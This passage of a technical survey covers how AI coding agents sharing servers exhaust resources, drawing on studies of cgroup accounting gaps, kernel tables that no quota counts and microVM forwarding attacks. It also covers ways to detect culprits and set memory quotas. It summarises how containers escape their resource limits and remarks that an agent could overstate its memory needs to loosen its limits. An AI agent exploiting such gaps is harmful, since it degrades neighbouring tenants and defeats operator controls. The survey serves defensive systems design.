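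Two recent research methods aim to predict when a service is close to this point. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses mathematical analysis to find the queue sizes, arrival rates, service rates and retry policies that make retry storms possible. An operator who used either method would still have to guess how agents will behave.

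The loop can also work through memory. Twitter engineers ran a peak-load test on a core service on a busy day. As the queue of requests grew, the service held more data in memory and spent more time on garbage collection, which finds memory that programs no longer need. This left less processor time for answering requests, so the queue grew further. The engineers reduced the load in steps until it was more than 20% lower than at a point before the peak, but the queue was still more than 50% longer than at that point, and the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

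On December 7, 2021, Amazon Web Services had an outage that lasted 9.3 hours. Routine maintenance set it off, not an attack. A planned expansion of a service triggered a hidden software bug, which produced a surge of traffic on the company's network. Connections timed out, clients retried, and the retries caused more timeouts. The outage affected rented servers, databases and Amazon's internal address system, and through them airlines, payment systems and household appliances.

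That outage is one of 22 metastable failures, from 11 organisations, that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied. They found nearly all of them by searching hundreds of public incident reports for signs of metastability. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The longest, at IBM, lasted over three days. At least four of Amazon's 15 major outages in the decade before the study were metastable. Because the researchers selected for metastability and companies mainly publish reports about their worst outages, these figures are weak evidence of how often an overload turns into a lasting failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* calls metastability a rare source of failure but a surprisingly common one among widely reported cloud outages. All the incidents in the survey date from 2021 or earlier, before companies ran language-model agents in large numbers.

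Stopping the agent that triggered a failure of this kind may not help, because the failure continues after the trigger is gone. In more than half of the surveyed incidents, engineers had to shed load, which means turning away requests from users who had done nothing wrong. A monitor that flags the heaviest current user could also flag the wrong one, because the agent may have finished its test run minutes earlier, and the heaviest users are then the clients that keep retrying.

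### Gradual and sudden harm

Heavy use of a shared queue or cache harms other users gradually. Each extra request slows the others a little, so an operator can see delays rise and act before anything fails. The agent's own requests wait in the same queue, so it could in principle notice the problem and slow down. A test with a few agents will also show some of the harm, letting the operator estimate the effect of a larger number.

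Connection tables cause failures suddenly when they fill up. In the worked example, the first four agents do not affect their neighbours, but the fifth breaks one connection in eight for everyone. A test with four agents would not have revealed this problem. Disks behave in the same way, since writes work normally until the last free block is used. Running out of memory is less sudden, because reclaim and swapping slow the neighbours down before the kernel kills anything. On a machine without swap space, that slowdown may last only seconds.

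Someone who monitors the host's connection table can still predict sudden harm. Linux reports how many entries are in use, and an alarm set at 80% of the table would have gone off before the fifth agent arrived, because four agents already fill 92% of it. The agents themselves usually can't see this count, because a sandbox that hides the host from the programs inside it normally hides the count too. An agent's first sign of trouble is therefore likely to be a failed connection, and its neighbours are losing connections at the same time.

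Gradual harm can also become sudden. Tenants can share processor time in any proportion, and losing some of it normally just slows a program down. But the database in the retry experiment recovered from a nine-second loss of processor time and not from a ten-second one. The timeout caused this by turning slightly late answers into failures, each of which created more work.

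## Why do limits on each sandbox miss some of what it uses?

An operator can use cgroups to cap a sandbox's memory, processor time and number of processes. A cap works only if the kernel counts the use of a resource and attributes it to the right tenant. Security researchers have found several kinds of use, in both containers and microVMs, that the kernel doesn't count or doesn't attribute to the right tenant. They wrote programs to exploit these gaps as much as possible, and none of their tests involved an AI agent. Their measurements show how much a limit can miss, and an ordinary agent would usually do far less harm.

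### Work that other processes do

When a process starts another one, Linux places the new process in the same cgroup, so a container can't get around its limits just by starting more processes. But kernel threads also write the container's data to disk and handle its network packets, and system services log its errors. Most of these threads and services run in other cgroups, so their processor time doesn't count against the container. Often they run in the root cgroup, which has no limits.

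*Houdini's Escape* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated five cases in which the limits on a container missed some of what it used. The researchers ran Docker, a popular container system, on a 12-core desktop and a 36-core Amazon server that they had rented for themselves.

| What the container caused | What did the work | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | Crash reporter | Up to 207 times the processor time charged to the container |
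| Early writing of file changes to disk | Kernel threads | A neighbour's sequential writes fell to 13% of normal speed on the server and 2% on the desktop |
| Log entries | Logging service | About 20% processor use on the server, and 2 MB of disk writes a second |
| Terminal output | Docker's own processes and kernel threads | About three times the container's limit |
| Network traffic through 10,000 firewall rules | Kernel packet handling | About 40% processor use on the desktop, mostly on one core |

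The crash reporter had the largest effect. When a program crashes, the kernel can start a second program that collects information for debugging. Because the kernel starts it, the reporter runs outside the container's cgroup and can use any core. On the Amazon server, a container limited to a tenth of one core kept the equivalent of 19 cores busy in this way. When the container was limited to 50 processes, the amplification was still about 144 times. A neighbour on a different core lost about 80% of its processor performance.

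In the disk case, it is hard to decide which container's limit the writes should count against. Linux normally holds new file data in memory and writes it to disk later, but any process can make it write all the machine's pending data at once. The container that kept doing this had written no data of its own, so its recorded disk traffic was zero. Gao and colleagues argue that counting the writes against that container would also be unfair, because the data belongs to neighbouring containers. They suggest limiting how often a container can trigger these writes.

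Uncharged work can also continue after the container stops causing it. On the desktop, log entries arrived faster than the slow disk could store them, so the logging service kept writing long after the container went idle.

Some of these cases resemble ordinary agent work. A coding agent may run a test suite that crashes hundreds of times or a command that prints far more than anyone will read. DeepSeek's runaway "yes" command is another such case, since a limit on the agent's own disk writes would probably not have counted what the platform's recording software wrote.

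Gao and colleagues found their cases by hand. McDonough, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *TORPEDO*, automated the search with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs and keeps the ones that produce interesting results. Theirs ran short sequences of kernel requests in three containers, each restricted to one core. In every round it calculated

δ = R − (A₁ + A₂ + A₃)

where R is the processor time that the whole machine used and each A is the amount allocated to one container. If the limits work, δ should be close to zero or below it. The fuzzer kept and varied the sequences that pushed it up.

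It rediscovered all the known cases, which still worked three years later on a newer kernel, and found new ones. For example, when a program asks for a type of network connection that the kernel doesn't support, the kernel starts a helper program to look for a suitable module. Repeated failed requests used about 120 times the processor time charged to the container.

When Docker removes a container, its management process has to clear away the container's directories. Clearing 20,000 directories took 15% of the machine's total processor capacity while it lasted, and clearing 100,000 took 25%. The container's limits can't apply to this work because the container no longer exists by then. This may matter more for agents than more dramatic findings do, because installing a large project's dependencies can create thousands of directories without any bad intent, and a platform that starts millions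 of sandboxes a day also has to remove them.

There are probably more cases than McDonough and colleagues' fuzzer found. They looked only for excess processor use, and the fuzzer needed about ten hours to cover what an ordinary kernel fuzzer covers in one, because it had to measure the whole machine in every round.

### Structures that no quota counts

A container can also exhaust resources that cgroups don't measure. *Demons in the Shared Kernel* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls them abstract resources, which are finite kernel variables and data structures that don't correspond to a piece of hardware. The version of cgroups that most systems used at the time had 13 controllers. Twelve dealt with physical resources such as memory and processor time. Only one dealt with an abstract resource, by limiting the number of processes.

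One example is the number of open files, which Linux totals across the whole machine. Once the total reaches a maximum, Linux refuses to open more. Starting a program requires opening its file, and network connections and timers also count as open files. In one test, a container reached the maximum within seconds while staying within a normal limit on processes. A second container on the machine still had free memory and processor time but couldn't run any new commands.

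To count such resources, the researchers wrote a program that analyses the kernel's source code. It looked for configurable values that the kernel checks before granting a request, which suggest a shared limit. It also looked for data protected by a lock or a special counter, which suggest that many processes change the data at once. The program then kept only the resources that a container could reach through the requests Docker allows by default.

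This left 1,844 candidates. The program removed 342 that namespaces or per-user limits appeared to protect. The researchers checked the rest by hand and removed 492 that can't run out, such as settings that are either on or off. Tests on a running system confirmed that programs could repeatedly use up 501 of the remaining 1,010.

A program can keep increasing its use of any of the 501 resources, but exhausting one wouldn't necessarily hurt a neighbour. Yang and colleagues measured the harm for only seven, which they picked because they already knew what exhausting them would do. The count of 501 may also be too low, because their machine lacked the hardware to test 92 of the 1,010 resources.

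They tried the seven on servers from four cloud companies.

| Resource | Effect of exhausting it | Clouds affected |
|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | No new processes | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Unwritten file data | Disk writes slow down by over 90% | Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba |
| File entries on a disk partition | No new files | Alibaba |
| Open files | No newly opened files or programs | All four |
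| Terminals | No new remote logins | All four |
| Tracked network connections | Lost packets | All four |
| Randomness for cryptography | Programs wait for random numbers | Microsoft, Alibaba |

The researchers set up these containers themselves, on servers nobody else was using. The cloud companies put different customers in separate virtual machines, so one customer couldn't have done this to another. The results apply to an operator who runs several agents' containers on one kernel, as DeepSeek does inside each of its virtual machines.

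Namespaces protect less than they appear to. A container with its own process namespace has private process numbers, but each of its processes also takes a number from the host's set, which all containers share. The controller that limits processes helps, but it doesn't count kernel threads started as a result of the container's actions. No namespace or controller covers the number of open files.

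Other designs reduced the problem without removing it. Two of the seven attacks, on open files and tracked connections, also worked against gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles most of a container's requests in a separate program before they reach the host kernel. On FreeBSD, another operating system, limits protected three of the five shared resources the researchers examined. On an emulator running Google's Fuchsia, one user could crash the whole system by using up the references that programs need to reach kernel objects.

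Yang and colleagues argue that a quota for every abstract resource would be impractical, because there are too many of these resources and the extra checks would slow the kernel down. Docker's security team told them that Docker can't enforce a limit the kernel doesn't provide. Six researchers from the original study later worked on a follow-up by Shen, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Understanding and Defeating Abstract Resource Attacks for Container Platforms*, which also covers defences.

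### Requests that a microVM passes to its host

A microVM has its own copy of most of these structures, but software on the host usually carries out the microVM's disk and network requests, and this uses the host kernel's memory, tables and threads. *Attacks are Forwarded* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied this in Kata Containers, which Alibaba uses, and in containers built on Amazon's Firecracker.

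Researchers ran a standard collection of Linux tests inside a microVM and recorded the requests that programs on the host then made to the host kernel. They also searched the source code for requests that a customer could trigger through the management interface. They reviewed these requests by hand for missing permission checks or rate limits.

The search led to eight attacks. Two were failures of permission, which let an attacker gain privileges on the host or, in one case, crash it. The other six used up host resources:

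- **Unwritten file data (two attacks).** Linux slows every writer to the speed of the disk when too much data is waiting in memory. On a test machine with 8 GB of memory, one microVM was enough to cause this. A neighbour's write speed fell by 93.4% with Kata and 86.7% with Firecracker. On cloud servers with 192 GB it took two microVMs, and the losses were 94.6% and 70.0%.
- **Tracked connections (two attacks).** Ten microVMs filled the host's connection table, and a neighbour lost between 45% and 60% of its packets.
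- **Network processing.** A host kernel thread that moved packets for a Kata microVM used about as much processor time again as the limit covered.
- **Timers.** Host threads that imitate a hardware clock for Firecracker did so much work for ten microVMs that a neighbour's processor performance fell by 75%. With one microVM the loss was only 3.3%.

The threshold for unwritten data on the 192 GB servers was 20% of memory, or roughly 38 GB. A single coding agent is unlikely to have that much waiting to be written at once, but hundreds of sandboxes unpacking files together might. The attacks on unwritten data and tracked connections also worked when Xiao and colleagues tested ordinary virtual machines.

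### Resources that outlive their limit

A container normally gets its namespaces and cgroup when it starts and loses both when it ends. Containers can also share a namespace, for example to exchange data through common memory. When one of them ends, the kernel removes its cgroup, but the shared namespace remains as long as another container uses it. Anything the first container left there also remains and no longer counts toward any container's own limit.

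*Losing the Beat* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the problem in all four container tools it tested: Docker, Podman, Pouch and Kubernetes. Depending on the tool, a container could leave behind shared memory, message queues, virtual network devices or finished processes that still held their process IDs. In one test, a container kept allocating resources, reached its limit, and restarted automatically with its recorded usage reset to zero. It used up the host's 8 GB of memory in about 23 seconds.

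A faulty program could do the same by accident, since this takes only a leak and an automatic restart, both of which are common. Shared namespaces are also fairly common. The researchers collected 824,353 GitHub projects that can run in containers, and about 16% had instructions that called for a shared namespace. Most of the popular projects they checked by hand shared a network namespace. About a tenth shared the namespace for communication between processes, and nearly nine in ten of those were for deep learning. The problem might affect an operator who splits an agent's tools across several linked containers, but not one who gives every agent an isolated container.

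A second limit around the whole group of containers solves the problem when they share namespaces only with one another, because resources left by a container that has ended still count toward the group's total. A group limit doesn't work for a container that shares a namespace with the host, because the group would have to include the host's services, and limiting those could destabilise the machine.

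### Which gaps have closed

Linux has dealt with some of these problems one at a time. The second version of cgroups can charge delayed disk writes to the container that produced the data. According to Heo's documentation, it also scales the threshold for unwritten data to the container's memory limit. This works on the most common Linux file systems, but on others Linux still charges the writes to the root cgroup. It should prevent much of the slowdown that Yang and colleagues measured between containers. But if one container forces its neighbours' data to disk, Linux would still charge those writes to the neighbours.

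The limit on open files has also changed. Since version 240, released in 2018, systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux distributions, has raised the machine-wide maximum to the highest possible value. According to its release notes, the kernel now counts the memory used by each open file toward the total for the cgroup that opened it. A container that opens too many files should therefore reach its own memory limit first. Yang and colleagues ran their local tests on a distribution with an older version of systemd. Linux also no longer makes programs wait for randomness in the way they described.

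Fixes for microVMs are less complete. The developers confirmed all eight problems that Xiao and colleagues reported. They fixed both permission failures but only one of the six resource problems, the connection table with Firecracker. For the other five, they suggested precautions that the operator has to take, such as limiting how fast a microVM may write or moving the host's helper threads into the microVM's cgroup. An operator who relies on default settings may not have done either.

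For shared namespaces, Li and colleagues wrote a kernel change that labels each resource with the cgroup responsible for it. When a container ends, any resources it leaves behind move to a reserve cgroup with its own limit. If another container then uses them, they count toward that container's usage instead. The change slowed standard benchmarks by less than 0.5% on average. It was still a proposal when they published it in February 2026, although Red Hat, which maintains Podman, had responded positively.

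Work done by kernel threads and system services is the hardest to count toward a container's limits, because one thread may serve hundreds of containers in a second. The kernel would have to record which container caused each piece of work and count it toward that container's limits. Gao and colleagues expect this to take a lot of development and to slow the machine down. Meanwhile, operators can turn off some of the features that trigger this work, such as crash reports for containers.

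Some sandboxes for agents deliberately do not address this problem. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox for agents that run on a developer's own computer. It restricts file access, network access and other permissions without administrator rights, and adds about five milliseconds to each command. But Wang and Zheng assume that nobody deliberately exhausts global kernel resources, and they recommend a microVM for hostile tenants on a shared machine.

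That is a reasonable choice for a laptop with one user. Sandlock also has memory and process limits, which work without cgroups by intercepting programs' requests to the kernel. Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for accidental overuse by buggy code, but they consider cgroups stronger against an attacker. They tested one process limit and one memory limit but no shared kernel table. On a crowded server, such a sandbox would need other protection, and the results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that a microVM provides only part of it.

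### Finding the culprit when no counter names it

If the kernel charges work to the wrong tenant, an operator can't find the source of that work by sorting tenants by recorded use. The operator can instead start by measuring the delays it causes. Since 2018, Linux has offered pressure stall information, which measures how much time programs lose waiting for processor time, memory or the disk, both across the whole machine and in each cgroup. It reports the percentage of time when at least one task was waiting and the percentage when all active tasks were. A value of 20% over the last ten seconds means two seconds of waiting.

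Pressure figures show an operator which agents are waiting for a resource, but not which agent is causing the shortage. An agent with high memory pressure may be the cause or may only be affected by it. Pressure figures are also poor at detecting full tables, because a program that can't open a file gets an error immediately instead of waiting. The figures can therefore stay near zero while every new command fails.

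*CPI²* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013) describes a Google system that starts from a slowed program and identifies a neighbour that may be causing the slowdown. The system monitors cycles per instruction (CPI), the average number of processor cycles a program needs for each instruction. A program's CPI rises when a neighbour pushes the program's data out of the shared cache. Quotas don't count cache use, but the processor can measure CPI with little overhead.

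The system measured each task for ten seconds every minute. Google often ran thousands of copies of the same task, so it could calculate a normal range for each job on each type of processor. A measurement more than two standard deviations above the average counted as an outlier, and the system searched for the cause after three outliers within five minutes.

The search compared the victim's bad minutes with the times at which each neighbour was busy. Let T be the threshold for an abnormal CPI and c the victim's CPI in a given minute. Let u be the share of the suspect's own processor time, over a window of about ten minutes, that fell in that minute. Each minute adds to the suspect's score:

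- u × (1 − T/c) if c is above T
- u × (c/T − 1), which is negative, if c is below T

A total of at least 0.35 made the neighbour a suspect. Suppose T is 2, and the victim's CPI is 4 in three of the ten minutes and 1.6 in the other seven. A neighbour that did 80% of its work in those three minutes scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. One that worked steadily scores 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.01, even if it used far more processor time in total. The test therefore depends on when a neighbour uses the processor, and heavy use alone doesn't make it a suspect.

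If the victim was a service that had to respond quickly and the suspect was a background job, the system could restrict the suspect for five minutes to a tenth of a core, or a hundredth for the least important jobs, and then check whether the victim recovered. Google found a suspect about 0.37 times per machine per day. For production jobs, slowing the suspect helped the victim in about 70% of cases. That success rate justifies a brief slowdown, but it would be a weak basis for killing a job or blaming its owner.

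Agents would make this method harder to use. It depends on knowing what is normal for the victim, which can be learned for a database that runs all year but is difficult to learn for an agent that gets a different task every hour. A ten-second measurement each minute would also miss many of the bursts that Zheng and colleagues recorded, which lasted seconds. And if several agents each cause a little of the harm at different times, each may score too low to be identified.

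Tracing tools for agents can also show why an agent ran a command. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records the messages between an agent and its language model, and the processes, files and network connections that follow. It matches the two records using timing, the text of commands, and which process started which. A second language model helps interpret the result. An operator could learn that memory use surged because an agent decided to rerun the whole test suite, or that an agent was stuck repeating a command that kept failing. The tool slowed the agents by less than 3%.

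This is most useful when the agent's own processes do the damage. If a crash reporter or a kernel thread does it, tracing parent processes won't lead back to the agent, so only the timing connects the two. On a machine with hundreds of agents, many will have run a command in the same second, so timing alone doesn't identify the one responsible.

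## How are quotas set, and why do AI agents strain them?

The kernel measures memory and processor time fairly well, but an operator still has to decide how much of each an agent may use. This is hard with coding agents because they use little most of the time and then need a lot for a second or two. Much of the evidence on agents comes from replays of recorded sessions.

### Limits on memory and processor time

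An operator can set a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit for a sandbox. The guaranteed amount, which the cluster software Kubernetes calls a request, determines how many sandboxes fit on a machine. The kernel kills a process in the sandbox if memory use reaches the hard limit. If the two figures are equal, the operator never promises more memory than the machine has. If the hard limit is higher, sandboxes can use spare memory for short bursts, but they can't all do so at once.

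Companies that train agents have made very different choices. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that sets each sandbox's memory guarantee equal to its hard limit, usually at 8 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). One of the service's server types has enough processors for 46 such sandboxes but enough memory for only 21, so more than half of the processor capacity stays unassigned. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a system that guarantees each sandbox 0.5 GiB and lets it use up to 16 GiB. When 252 sandboxes run at once, the guarantees total 126 GiB and the hard limits total 4,032 GiB.

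When a sandbox exceeds a soft memory limit, the kernel slows it down instead of killing processes. This works well only if the sandbox holds memory it can do without.

Processor time is easier to divide, because a program that gets less of it usually runs more slowly. Linux gives each cgroup a weight, which is 100 by default. If three busy sandboxes have weights of 100, 100 and 200, they get a quarter, a quarter and half of the processor time. When the third is idle, the other two split its share. An operator can also cap a sandbox's processor time in each short period, usually a tenth of a second. A sandbox that reaches its cap has to pause until the next period, even if processors are free. Memory limits need harsher enforcement because pausing a program doesn't free its memory.

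### Token buckets and admission control

Services that receive requests often use a token bucket to limit the rate. The bucket holds up to b credits and gains r credits a second. Each request spends one credit, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait. Engineers call the credits tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that language models read. Over t seconds, the bucket lets through at most

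b + rt

requests. Yan and colleagues use token buckets to limit how fast training jobs create sandboxes. In one group of earlier training runs, jobs requested 1.8 sandboxes a second on average but 132 in the busiest second. If b were 20 and r were 10, a burst of that size would take about 11 seconds to clear, and the cluster would never receive more than 30 requests in one second.

Amazon's limit has two gaps. No budget covers several jobs together, so two jobs that start together can send requests at twice the intended rate. The burst of 132 requests came from two runs that started together. Also, when the program that manages the shared budget returns certain errors, the software creates a sandbox directly, without using a credit. In one experiment, this happened for 4.3% of the sandboxes that graded agents' work.

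Admission control determines whether a new sandbox may start. At DeepSeek, a central program chooses a machine for each new sandbox, using load figures that it refreshes periodically. During a burst of thousands of requests, these figures quickly become outdated, and sending every request to the machine listed as least loaded would soon overload it. The program therefore picks a few machines at random and chooses the least loaded of those. The chosen machine then checks its own capacity and can still refuse the sandbox. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for whole clusters, in which the destination cluster makes the final decision.

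A limit on each sandbox doesn't restrict how many sandboxes someone starts. DeepSeek also sets quotas for whole projects, and Huang and colleagues explain that both people and agents can manage them. An agent with the right permission can create a subproject, give it part of the project's quota and let others manage it. The subproject can't exceed its parent's limits, and nobody can grant a permission they don't hold. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to get more resources by splitting its work among helpers.

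A machine that stops admitting new sandboxes can still run out of memory, because existing ones keep the memory they hold and can use more. The system in *Arctic-SWE* stops admitting sandboxes when 85% of a machine's usable memory is in use and starts again below 75%. On a machine with 1,000 GiB of usable memory, the 85% threshold leaves 150 GiB for growth. Ten sandboxes could use all of it if each grew from 0.5 GiB to its limit of 16 GiB.

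A more cautious operator can reserve each agent's predicted peak memory before it starts. Muku (2026) tested this in *MemMux* with twelve simulated agents, each using about 1.5 GiB, on a machine with 15.3 GiB of memory. Without any control, the agents filled the memory and pushed about 2 GiB onto disk. With a budget of 7,500 MiB, they peaked at 7,479 MiB and swapped nothing to disk, but only about five could run at a time. Muku didn't measure how much longer all twelve took to finish. Prediction was also easy in this test because Muku had matched the simulated agents' memory use to the amount the software reserved.

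### Dividing several resources fairly

For a single resource, the usual rule is max-min fairness. Each tenant gets an equal share, and whatever some don't need is split among the others. If three tenants share 12 processor cores and one needs only 2, the other two get 5 each. This rule isn't enough when one tenant mostly needs memory and another mostly needs processors, because it is unclear what an equal share would be.

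*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed comparing tenants by their dominant share, the largest fraction of any one resource that a tenant holds. In the paper's example, tenants A and B share 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPU.

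Suppose A runs x tasks and B runs y. Equal dominant shares require

2x/9 = y/3

so y = 2x/3. The tasks must also fit on the machine:

- CPUs: x + 3y ≤ 9
- Memory: 4x + y ≤ 18

Substituting y = 2x/3 into the CPU limit gives 3x ≤ 9, so A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2. A then holds two thirds of the memory (12 of 18 GB), and B holds two thirds of the CPUs (6 of 9). The tasks use all the CPUs and leave 4 GB of memory free. If the operator had split the machine in half instead, each tenant would have had 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, so A could have run only 2 tasks and B only 1.

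A scheduler can reach the same result without solving equations. It always gives the next task to the tenant with the smallest dominant share.

| Step | Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22% | 0% |
| 2 | B | 22% | 33% |
| 3 | A | 44% | 33% |
| 4 | B | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | A | 67% | 67% |

This method protects only the resources that the scheduler counts. The design note *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* for kube-batch, a Kubernetes scheduler, defines a job's share as the largest of its shares of CPU, memory and GPU. Suppose another tenant on the example machine runs web crawlers, each of which needs half a CPU and 1 GB of memory but keeps 60,000 entries in a connection table with room for 262,144. Four crawlers give the tenant a dominant share of only 22%, so the scheduler would still give it priority over A and B, even though its connections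 fill 92% of the table.

In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a limit leaves out a resource. They built a mock language-model service that accepted up to 60 requests and 12,000 model tokens a second. If requests average more than 200 tokens, the service reaches its token limit before its request limit. Then, the systems that counted only requests served high-priority and low-priority work equally, although the operator had told them to favour high-priority work.

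The researchers' own system kept the right order. Before each call, it checks three layers of token buckets, which cover the whole service, each priority level, and each tenant's dominant share. It has to estimate how many tokens a call will use, so it corrects the bucket after the answer arrives. The tenants in this test were ordinary automated workflows, but agents that share one account at a model provider face the same two limits.

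Parkes, Procaccia and Shah point out in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that this line of work assumes users need resources in fixed proportions, as A and B do. The proportions a coding agent needs change as it works. Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentCgroup, found that the correlation between an agent's processor and memory use ranged from −0.84 to +0.50, depending on the task. To apply dominant resource fairness to agents, an operator would first have to decide which moment of an agent's work to count.

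### What coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues measured this demand by running the coding agent Claude Code on tasks from open-source projects, in containers without resource limits. They recorded memory and processor use every second across 144 runs: 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, and 33 of the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models from before the large gains in ability in 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

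| Measurement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average processor use, as a share of one core | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Memory use early in the task | 183 MB | 188 MB |
| Share of running time spent on tool calls | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| Share of memory bursts that fell within tool calls | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| Tasks with retry loops | 85% | 97% |
| Share of running time spent in retry loops | 7.4% | 20.5% |

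The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Commands such as test suites typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. Memory use could grow by as much as 3 GB in a second. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB in the lightest task to about 4 GB in the heaviest, a 20-fold difference, although every task ran in the same kind of container.

In the most extreme task, peak memory use was 15.4 times the average. Citing earlier studies, Zheng and colleagues contrast this with ratios of about 1.5 for cloud functions and 2 to 3 for ordinary online services. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compares the most extreme agent task with typical values for the other programs.

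The retry loops make a fixed limit less reliable over time. Zheng and colleagues counted a loop whenever an agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one agent did so 56 times. The count probably includes a lot of sensible debugging, in which the agent edits a file between test runs. But memory could build up from one attempt to the next, in the worst case by 502 MB, so a limit high enough for the first test run might be too low for the fifth.

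### Too high or too low

If an operator reserves 4,060 MB for each agent, the peak of the most extreme task, about 93% of that memory is unused on average. A 128 GB machine could then hold only about 32 agents, which would use about 6 GB together when all were waiting for their models. If the operator instead sets the hard limit at the average of 264 MB, the kernel kills a process as soon as a large test starts.

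A kill can do more damage to an agent than to an ordinary web service. Claude Code ran inside the container in these experiments, so killing everything in the container would also destroy the agent's conversation with the model and minutes of work. Restarting is also slow, as starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total task time. The new attempt may also produce a different solution. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent wrote a different solution each time, taking 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

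Operators can avoid part of this loss. By default, the kernel kills only the largest process in the sandbox, which during a test run is probably the test. The agent can then read the error and try something else. Yan and colleagues at Amazon run the agent's loop outside the sandbox, so killing a process inside the sandbox can't erase the conversation. Muku's software stores an agent's working files and a record of its unsaved changes before killing the agent. With these measures, a low memory limit destroys less work, but the agent still can't finish a test that exceeds it.

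### A separate limit for each command

Zheng and colleagues responded by designing AgentCgroup, which puts each command in its own cgroup inside the agent's cgroup. A small program intercepts each command, creates the inner cgroup, measures how much memory the command uses and removes the cgroup afterwards. The operator can allow a test suite more memory than a file search, while the outer cgroup still limits the agent as a whole.

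When memory runs short, the system first delays low-priority commands that request more. If that isn't enough, it freezes them, which stops them from running but preserves their state, and it kills them only as a last resort.

Before running a command, the agent can also declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the system sets a soft limit to match. If the command still fails, the system sends the agent a message in plain English that gives the peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. An ordinary program couldn't do much with such a message, but a language model might respond by running one test file instead of the whole suite. The declarations are only advice, so an agent that always claimed to need a lot would presumably get looser limits.

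Zheng and colleagues tested part of this design on the three-session replay described earlier, in which two of the three processes survived without any control. One session had high priority, and the other two had low priority and a soft limit of 400 MB each. With AgentCgroup, all three finished within the same 1,100 MB. The system delayed the low-priority sessions' memory requests 239 times, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, the high-priority session's 95th-percentile wait for memory fell from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

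These results show that brief delays can prevent a kill when the sessions' peaks exceed the available memory only slightly. They don't show whether agents can predict their own needs or make good use of the messages, because the test replayed recordings instead of running live agents. The test also used only three sessions on one small computer, so the results may not hold for hundreds of agents on a server. The prototype needed changes to Linux that Linux developers were still reviewing.

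### When delays turn into stalls

AgentCgroup did much worse in a later test by Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026). *TenonAgent* compared it with their own system on a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GiB of memory. They submitted about 72 tasks within ten seconds, replaying recorded commands in real sandboxes. One batch, of scientific data-analysis tasks, took 43.4 minutes with no control, because many tasks ran out of memory and had to restart. It took 293.4 minutes with AgentCgroup and 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent.

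AgentCgroup prevented crashes, but some tasks legitimately needed more than their soft limit of 400 MB, so the kernel kept slowing them down and trying to reclaim memory they were still using. Zhang and colleagues saw heavy disk traffic while the tasks barely advanced. They attribute this partly to swapping, although they also report turning swapping off for the sandboxes. The kernel could still have discarded cached files that the programs then had to read again, which would also cause heavy disk traffic and slow progress. Raising the soft limit removed the stalls but brought back the crashes.

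Zhang and colleagues had a stake in the result and chose the settings for the rival system. They say their version of AgentCgroup sorts tasks into high and low demand in advance, so the test is weak evidence about limits that change with each command. It does show that a soft limit is a poor substitute for enough memory when a program needs all the memory it holds.

TenonAgent acts before each command starts. It predicts the command's average and peak memory use and counts an amount between the two against the machine's budget:

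charge = (1 − α) × average + α × peak

Here α is the total charge for commands already running, divided by a threshold that the operator sets, and capped at 1. Suppose the threshold is 6 GB and a new command is expected to use 300 MB on average and 2,000 MB at its peak. If the charges for running commands total 1.5 GB, α is 0.25 and the new command is charged 725 MB. If they total 4.5 GB, α is 0.75 and it is charged 1,575 MB. The system therefore overcommits more when the machine is fairly empty and less as it fills. A command that doesn't fit has to wait.

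The prediction identified 83% of the commands that needed more than 1 GiB. When the researchers predicted a command's memory use only from the previous command's, they identified just 49%. This supports the view of Zheng and colleagues that past use is a poor guide to an agent's next step. Adding information about the command itself makes prediction useful, but not reliable.

To deal with wrong predictions, TenonAgent checks memory ten times a second and withholds processor time from sandboxes whose memory use is growing too fast, since a program that isn't running can't allocate more memory. In a test with 8 GB of memory and without this check, three tasks ran out of memory and the batch took 44% longer.

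Zheng and colleagues argued that software outside the kernel reacts too slowly to an agent's bursts. TenonAgent compensates for this delay by keeping some memory in reserve. A sandbox growing at 3 GB a second could add about 300 MB between two checks, which is less than the 1 GB reserve recommended for an 8 GB machine. With a reserve of only 5%, or about 400 MB, some tasks failed unless the system also began freeing memory earlier.

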